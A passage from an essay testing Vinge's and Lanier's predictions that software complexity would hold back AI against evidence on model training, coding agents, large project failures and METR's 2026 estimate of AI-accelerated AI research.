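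He also thought the belief did immediate harm, because people who expect computers to become intelligent put up with bad software in the meantime. He blamed it for the features in Microsoft Word that guess what the user meant to type, which almost everyone he asked hated. Kurzweil answered that sceptics can always say AI has achieved little, because people stop calling something AI once it works. This is a fair answer to the charge that AI had achieved nothing, but it doesn't address the complaint about bad software.

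Lanier's future also has much better hardware than Vinge's. He expected that if Moore's law lasted another twenty or thirty years while software stayed mediocre, almost everyone alive would be busy looking after computers. He called the result "a planet of helpdesks". Lanier's version is more believable as economics, because his customers are locked in and have to keep paying, whereas Vinge's give up on faster machines. He thought bad software would even help the species to survive, by keeping dangerous biotechnology expensive. He feared that only the very rich would be able to afford near-immortality.

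The two also disagreed about how programs age. In his 2006 essay for Cato Unbound, Lanier calls every program mortal, because it runs only as long as everything around it still fits perfectly, and he notes that NASA cannot read much of its own digital data. Vinge's traders run code that is five thousand years old because nobody ever switched off the old environment, and each new layer kept the one beneath it running. Lanier's point is a more serious problem for Vinge's Wheel of Time, in which archaeologists recover software after civilisation collapses. People who find a disc of programs without the machines that ran them may have only random-looking marks.

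### The complexity ceiling

Lanier came closest to Vinge's wording in his 2002 essay "The Complexity Ceiling". Lewis (2018), in *Phenotropic Programming?*, quotes him as saying that engineers' ability to analyse and manage software limits how complex it can be, and that software "as we know it" had already reached the ceiling. Vinge suggested much the same at USENIX in 2005.

Lanier put a limit on program size in an interview published in January 2003. According to *Interview with Jaron Lanier on "Phenotropic" Development* (Sky Lemon, 2003), a post on the technology site Slashdot, he said programmers would never write programs bigger than about 10 million lines, however fast processors became, unless they found a different way of working. After readers complained, Lanier admitted on his website that the number was wrong and should have been higher, but said the value wasn't important to the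 idea. The value does matter for testing the idea, and Windows XP, on sale since 2001, already had about 40 million lines.

Lanier (2003), in *Why Gordian Software Has Convinced Me to Believe in the Reality*, blamed brittleness on protocols, the exact codes in which one part of a program passes messages to another. He wanted the parts to interpret one another through approximate pattern recognition, much as people recognise faces, so that small errors would be constant but harmless. Lewis describes Lanier's example of separately written heart and lung simulations, in which the lung program would infer a heartbeat from the movement of fluid and tissue instead of receiving a message. Lanier called this approach "phenotropic" software. Lewis found only a little research that had taken it up in the following fifteen years, including a system that could identify an oven by its energy use.

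Lanier and Kurzweil, who agreed on little else, both expected pattern recognition to get programmers past brittleness. Vinge thought it might too. His USENIX notes list neural networks and programming as "training/teaching" among the kinds of software he expected just before the Singularity, and he added that hardware might now be powerful enough for such methods. He put them in a different scenario from Legacy Software Forever, and never said why programmers in Legacy Software Forever would not try them. Lanier wrote in 2006 that brittle software would greatly slow any sudden takeoff, but that a future of capable robots and fabulously rich owners became possible if somebody solved the problem. He warned readers not to believe every computer scientist who claimed to have solved it.

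### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. Extracts in the reading notes *Existential risk from AI* show that they named Vinge and Kurzweil as the futurists they disagreed with. They said the Singularity might happen one day but would be "a very long time coming".

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out Allen and Greaves's reasoning. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and researchers could get that software by understanding the brain scientifically, by copying a brain, or by building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these likely by 2045, the date Kurzweil had predicted. They argued that science advances irregularly and that each discovery about the mind exposes another, more complicated level,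 a problem they called the complexity brake. In a passage reproduced in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they described the brain as "getting harder as we learn more". Copying a brain would not avoid the problem, they argued, just as a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, an analogy that appears in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*.

Vinge's argument differs from Allen and Greaves's. Sura knows exactly what she wants a program to do for the coldsleep coffins, but she has trouble finding one among the mass of existing programs and trusting it. Even a brilliant theory of the mind would not help her with that. Allen and Greaves were writing about people who don't know what to program, a problem that perfectly tidy code would not solve.

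AI Impacts judged that the article did not offer enough evidence to settle whether progress was too slow, since nobody had comparable measures of how far brain science and AI had come or had still to go. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, disputed the premise, arguing that scanning lets people model systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves's bird example is a reasonable answer to that, but a much weaker answer to someone who trains a system on examples, since training requires neither the diagram nor an understanding of how the parts work.

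Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read his book. His main answer repeated his 2001 reply to Lanier, in which he estimated that the human genome holds only about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, while a description of the brain's connections would take about a million times more. He argued that the brain must therefore grow from fairly compact instructions and organise itself through experience, so researchers need not understand every connection. This is a good argument against having to catalogue the whole brain, but short instructions can still be very hard to discover, and a genome works only inside a cell with the machinery to read it.

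Kurzweil also had an example of progress in software. The mathematician Martin Grötschel had found that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 in the speedup, and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. For that problem, software had improved far more than hardware, the reverse of what Murphy's counterpoint predicts.

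The novelist and former Microsoft engineer Ramez Naam, like Lanier, worried about what happens after the first AI. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes his example, which assumes, as a guess, that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only about 1.4 times as intelligent as the team (the square root of two), or about 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. This would rule out runaway improvement only if the AI had no more time than the team. On the same assumption, an AI with twice as long could design a successor as intelligent as itself, and with longer still it could design a more intelligent one.

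### What Lanier has said since 2023

Lanier still objects to the idea of AI, but he has stopped arguing that brittle software will prevent it. In his New Yorker essay *There is no AI* (2023), he writes that digital things have had a "brittle quality" that forces people to conform to them, and that many of the uses of AI he likes make computers less rigid. AI now helps with the fault he complained of in 2000. He thinks the name is misleading because he sees the technology as a new form of collaboration among the people whose work goes into it.

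He also told the *Guardian* that the idea of AI surpassing human ability is "silly because it's made of human abilities" (Nielsen, 2023, *Jaron Lanier Interview With The Guardian*). He said that a car goes faster than a runner, but nobody concludes that it has become a better runner. This comparison is about how people should describe what machines can do, whereas Vinge's Singularity depends on the abilities themselves.

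Lanier's two objections of 2000 were separable, and he has kept the one that better software could not refute. In a 2025 interview with The Creative Process he repeated his point about Turing, now using social media as the example of people letting algorithms make them stupid. His other objection in 2000 was that humans had given no evidence of being able to write software that could start machines designing their successors. Brown University's *Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI all wrong* (2026) reports that in a lecture there in April 2026 he criticised the culture, economics and politics around AI and asked for credit for the people whose writing it draws on, but was "kind of down with" the tool itself. The scientific question that interested him there was why language models, which he described as doing statistics on the order of words, work as well as they do.

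## Has software complexity held AI back so far?

Falling demand for hardware should be the easiest of Vinge's symptoms to spot, but demand has risen enormously. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the leading AI company Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. An amended filing soon raised the figure to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due within a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Some of this money may never be spent, because $213.8 billion of the earlier total is subject to conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). But Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026 alone, according to The News International's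 *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Moore's law in the strict sense has slowed, though engineers mostly blame physics and the price of new factories, not a shortage of customers. Vinge expected simple, regular circuits to stagnate last, and his USENIX notes give "RAM and DSP logic" as examples. He was wrong about some kinds of memory. The memory cells inside processors barely shrank between two recent generations of chips at TSMC, the largest contract manufacturer, while the logic around them kept shrinking. His DSP example was better. Digital signal processing (DSP) circuits repeatedly multiply pairs of numbers and add up the results. Neural networks spend most of their time on the same operation, and AI processors devote much of their area to it.

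The splendid entertainment and enormous databases on Vinge's list have helped AI. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained the image-recognition network AlexNet on two graphics cards made for video games, and its success drew many researchers to neural networks. Language models later learned from the huge amount of text people had put online for other reasons. Vinge's fear that materials science would have to do without new computers has not come true.

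### Large projects still fail

Vinge was right about large software projects. The engineer Robert Charette examined their failures for IEEE Spectrum in 2005, the year of the USENIX talk, and again in November 2025. Over those twenty years, annual global IT spending more than tripled after inflation, to $5.6 trillion, but he found no marked improvement in success rates. One of his cases is Phoenix, a payroll system for Canadian government employees. Its builders had to reproduce about 80,000 pay rules from 105 union agreements. It went live in 2016, paid many people the wrong amount, and has cost more than C$5 billion.

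Air traffic control, Vinge's example of automation going wrong, failed seriously in Britain in August 2023. The software that processes flight plans received one for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris whose route included two places with the same abbreviation, thousands of miles apart. The program could not interpret the route and shut itself down, as did the backup, which ran the same program. Controllers had to enter plans by hand, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers. No aircraft collided, partly because the designers had made the system stop when it could not interpret a plan.

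In 2005 the FBI, which Vinge had cited, abandoned a case-management system after spending about $170 million on it. The bureau then paid for a replacement, which it finished in 2012. Such failures have been expensive and embarrassing, but they have not caused the general retreat from computing that Vinge's argument depends on.

### Who writes the software?

The first symptom on Vinge's 2007 list was that creating software would remain the domain of software engineering. The News International reports that AI now writes over 75 per cent of Google's production code, and that the share of code changes with about 75 per cent AI involvement rose from about 44 per cent in April 2026 to 91 per cent in September. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed shares of 80 to 90 per cent, according to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

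These figures measure who wrote the code, which is only part of the work. Huxiu also reports that 11.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's code changes were fully autonomous, meaning a person gave instructions fewer than three times. In the other 88 per cent, people set the direction, corrected the AI repeatedly or rewrote important parts themselves. So engineers at these companies write much less code than they used to, but they still do software engineering.

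### A short program that trains a large model

AI developers avoided the difficulty of writing a mind by hand. They write a fairly short program that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters, until those numbers produce the behaviour the developers want.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published a small example called nanochat in October 2025. It contains everything needed to train a simple chatbot and talk to it, in about 8,300 lines of code. The basic version trains a model with 561 million parameters, or about 68,000 for every line of code. Training takes about four hours, and renting the processors costs roughly $100. Changing the number of layers from 20 to 32 gives a model with 1.9 billion parameters and hardly lengthens the program.

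Most of the training consists of repeating one procedure:

1. The program gives the model a passage of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word.
2. The program calculates a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 4.6 if *p* was 0.01 and 0.7 if *p* was 0.5.
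3. It uses calculus to work out how a small change in each parameter would affect the penalty, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it.

After training on billions of pieces of text, the model can write grammatical sentences and answer simple questions, though nobody programmed any grammar into it. Kurzweil had argued along these lines in his 2001 reply to Lanier. The complexity comes from the training text, which took millions of people decades to write. The 8,300 lines of code also depend on much other people's software, including Linux, so the model is still trained on a machine that counts seconds from the start of 1970.

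Besides training, Vinge's USENIX list of near-Singularity software includes what he called "Mongo Projects". These are very large and have vague specifications, but the customers are sure they will recognise success when they see it. A helpful chatbot is a good example. Nobody can write down exactly what makes an answer helpful, but people can usually say which of two answers is better, and developers can train a model on thousands of these judgements. They don't have to list every case in advance, which is much of what makes a payroll system hard to build.

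### Was Murphy's counterpoint right?

Trained systems still show the poor returns on hardware that Vinge described in Murphy's counterpoint. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the average penalty was roughly proportional to *C* to the power −0.05, where *C* is the amount of computation used in training. Doubling *C* reduces the penalty by about 3 per cent, and multiplying it by a thousand reduces it by about 29 per cent. This is a power law, but its exponent is so small that it looks very much like Vinge's logarithm over any range that developers can afford to test.

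Vinge thought returns like these would disappoint customers. But a slightly lower penalty can mean that a model does a task it would otherwise fail, so developers kept buying more hardware. They also improved their methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. Murphy's counterpoint could still be true, because it describes the best possible software. The programmers of 2012 may have been far below that limit, in which case it was not what held them back.

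Vinge also expected software just before the Singularity to waste computing power on a scale that would make the programmers of 2005 "look like Scrooge". He was right, since a language model may use many billions of multiplications to add two small numbers. But he also listed bloat as a symptom of Legacy Software Forever, so we can't use it to tell which of the two futures is arriving.

### Do trained models escape brittleness?

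Lanier complained that a small change to a program usually breaks it, but trained models often survive much larger changes. In *SparseGPT* (2023), Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh deleted at least half the parameters of models with about 175 billion, adjusted the rest to compensate, and lost very little accuracy. No one would expect an operating system to start with half its lines deleted. Models can also handle misspelt questions, which would stop many ordinary programs.

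However, Mengxia Yu and colleagues found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) that removing a single parameter can make some models produce gibberish. Small changes to inputs can also have large effects. Melanie Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only the spacing, punctuation and similar formatting of test questions, and the accuracy of one Llama 2 model varied by up to 76 percentage points. That model is now very old, and newer ones are generally less sensitive to such changes, but developers still cannot list in advance which inputs will cause problems.

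Training has made brittleness less common and harder to find. A programmer can fix a faulty payroll program by finding and correcting the wrong line, but a trained model that gives a confident wrong answer has no such line, and retraining it to fix one answer may change others. Vinge asked in 2005 whether anyone should trust life-critical applications to software like this. Developers often avoid the question by having a trained model write an ordinary program, which people can test and then run without the model. That program is as brittle as any other, and somebody has to maintain it.

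### AI agents as archaeologists

Much of the work that Vinge gave his programmer-archaeologists now goes to AI agents, which are models that can search files, edit code and run programs by themselves. For example, programmers on Google's advertising system had long ago assumed that 32 bits were enough for an identification number, and thousands of other pieces of code relied on this. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci et al., 2025) describes how three developers changed the numbers to 64 bits. A tool traced the places that might use each number, a model proposed edits, automatic tests rejected many of the bad ones, and people reviewed the rest. Over twelve months, the team made 93,574 edits, of which the model wrote 69 per cent. The developers, who knew the work well, estimated that the job took half as long as earlier migrations by hand, but they had no control group to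 check this against.

AI can also rebuild entire programs, as Pham wanted to do. The research group Epoch AI and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, created a benchmark called MirrorCode, in which agents work unaided for up to weeks at a time to reproduce real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The best model scored 56 per cent by July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). This impressive result suggests that the labour of a rewrite will become a much weaker objection. It is less relevant to Bret's other objection, that a new system would not be consistent with everything built on the old one. An agent on the benchmark can aim to match one existing program, whereas the Qeng Ho would have had to match thousands of applications, many of which nobody had looked at for centuries.

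Agents have done worse when they had to keep changing the same code. In *SlopCodeBench*, Gabriel Orlanski and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 20 programming problems, with requirements that arrived in a total of 93 stages. Each model had to build on its own earlier work, and none completed any problem from beginning to end. The code became more repetitive in about 90 per cent of the runs, and its complexity became more concentrated in a few large functions in 80 per cent. The researchers also tracked human-written projects over time, and these stayed about the same.

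*SWE-CI* (Jialong Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 tasks taken from the histories of real projects, each covering an average of 233 days and 71 successive changes. Most models broke something that had previously worked in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both from Anthropic's Claude Opus series, avoided this in more than half. Both studies date from early 2026 and today's best models are considerably stronger, so the scores are probably out of date. The large gap between models in *SWE-CI* also suggests that developers can train this weakness away. If they don't, agents will produce legacy code much faster than people did.

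It is harder to say how much agents help a human expert who already knows the code. In METR's trial of early 2025, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19 per cent longer with it, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. That result is probably out of date. In a follow-up reported in February 2026, developers from the first trial took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent less, though the uncertainty ranges for both groups included no effect. METR thought the real benefit was probably larger, because many developers had declined to take part or held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

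### Finding old flaws faster than people can fix them

Agents are also very good at finding dangerous flaws in old software. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of security flaws that its models have found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws in the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent of them.

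Some of the remaining flaws will be minor, and some were probably reported too recently for anyone to have dealt with them. Even so, the numbers show that finding a flaw is very different from fixing it. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to confirm that the flaw is real, write a correction and make sure it does not break other software that relies on the old behaviour. AI can help with each step, but a maintainer who merges a correction without understanding it may add another flaw.

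Human review is also a problem in ordinary software development. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a study, covered by Ars Technica that October, in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because human reviewers could not keep up.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If software complexity were holding AI back, developers should find it harder and harder to improve their models, even with AI to help them. Toner, Beers and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers see the growing use of AI in research as evidence that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

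The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They compared the rate of progress since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, using Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Their main estimate was that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

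There are good reasons for caution. The estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is also getting harder.

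Google's account is more mixed. A heading in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google credited the model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. Yet The News International reports that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, in an interview published on 29 November, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent progress. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that he did not claim the process runs on its own.

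Both statements could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab may need more and more help from AI to keep progressing at its usual rate. But Kavukcuoglu was explaining a successful run of products to a newspaper, and the safety report is the more careful document.

### Computing power, human review or complexity?

An estimate by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra shows where the remaining limits might lie. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the doubling that METR found and treats progress as having two sources, better methods and more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute one unit per year. If computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three to double the total from two units to four, so methods must improve three times as fast as before.

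Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. If computing power for experiments has not changed, researchers need nine times as much effective labour to discover methods three times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates four to nine times as much, then raises the estimate to perhaps ten because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report an improvement of about twelve times.

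The square root is an assumption, and people are poor judges of their own productivity, as METR's first trial found. But if the model is even roughly right, a tenfold increase in the work researchers can do only doubles the rate of progress, in large part because computing power is scarce. This is the opposite of the Age of Failed Dreams, in which people lack software rather than computing power.

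Huxiu makes a similar point about physical limits, arguing that large models take months to train and data centres take years to build. It adds that AI can check its own work in a game or a mathematical proof, but has no such test for a new scientific idea or a choice between competing values. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

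The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes detailed predictions about AI, now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says that even the group's most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given less than a 4 per cent chance to an acceleration as large as the one METR's report implies. METR's report was, it says, the biggest single reason the forecast changed. The new forecast is therefore mostly a judgement about what METR's findings mean, and adds little independent evidence that complexity will not become a problem later.

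Human review is the limit closest to the one Vinge described, because reviewers must understand the code, and a large old system can be more than anyone can understand. The share of Google DeepMind's code changes that still need human help does not measure how often complexity was the reason. An engineer may step in because the AI has misread complex code, but also because the engineer has changed the plan or company policy requires someone to approve the result.
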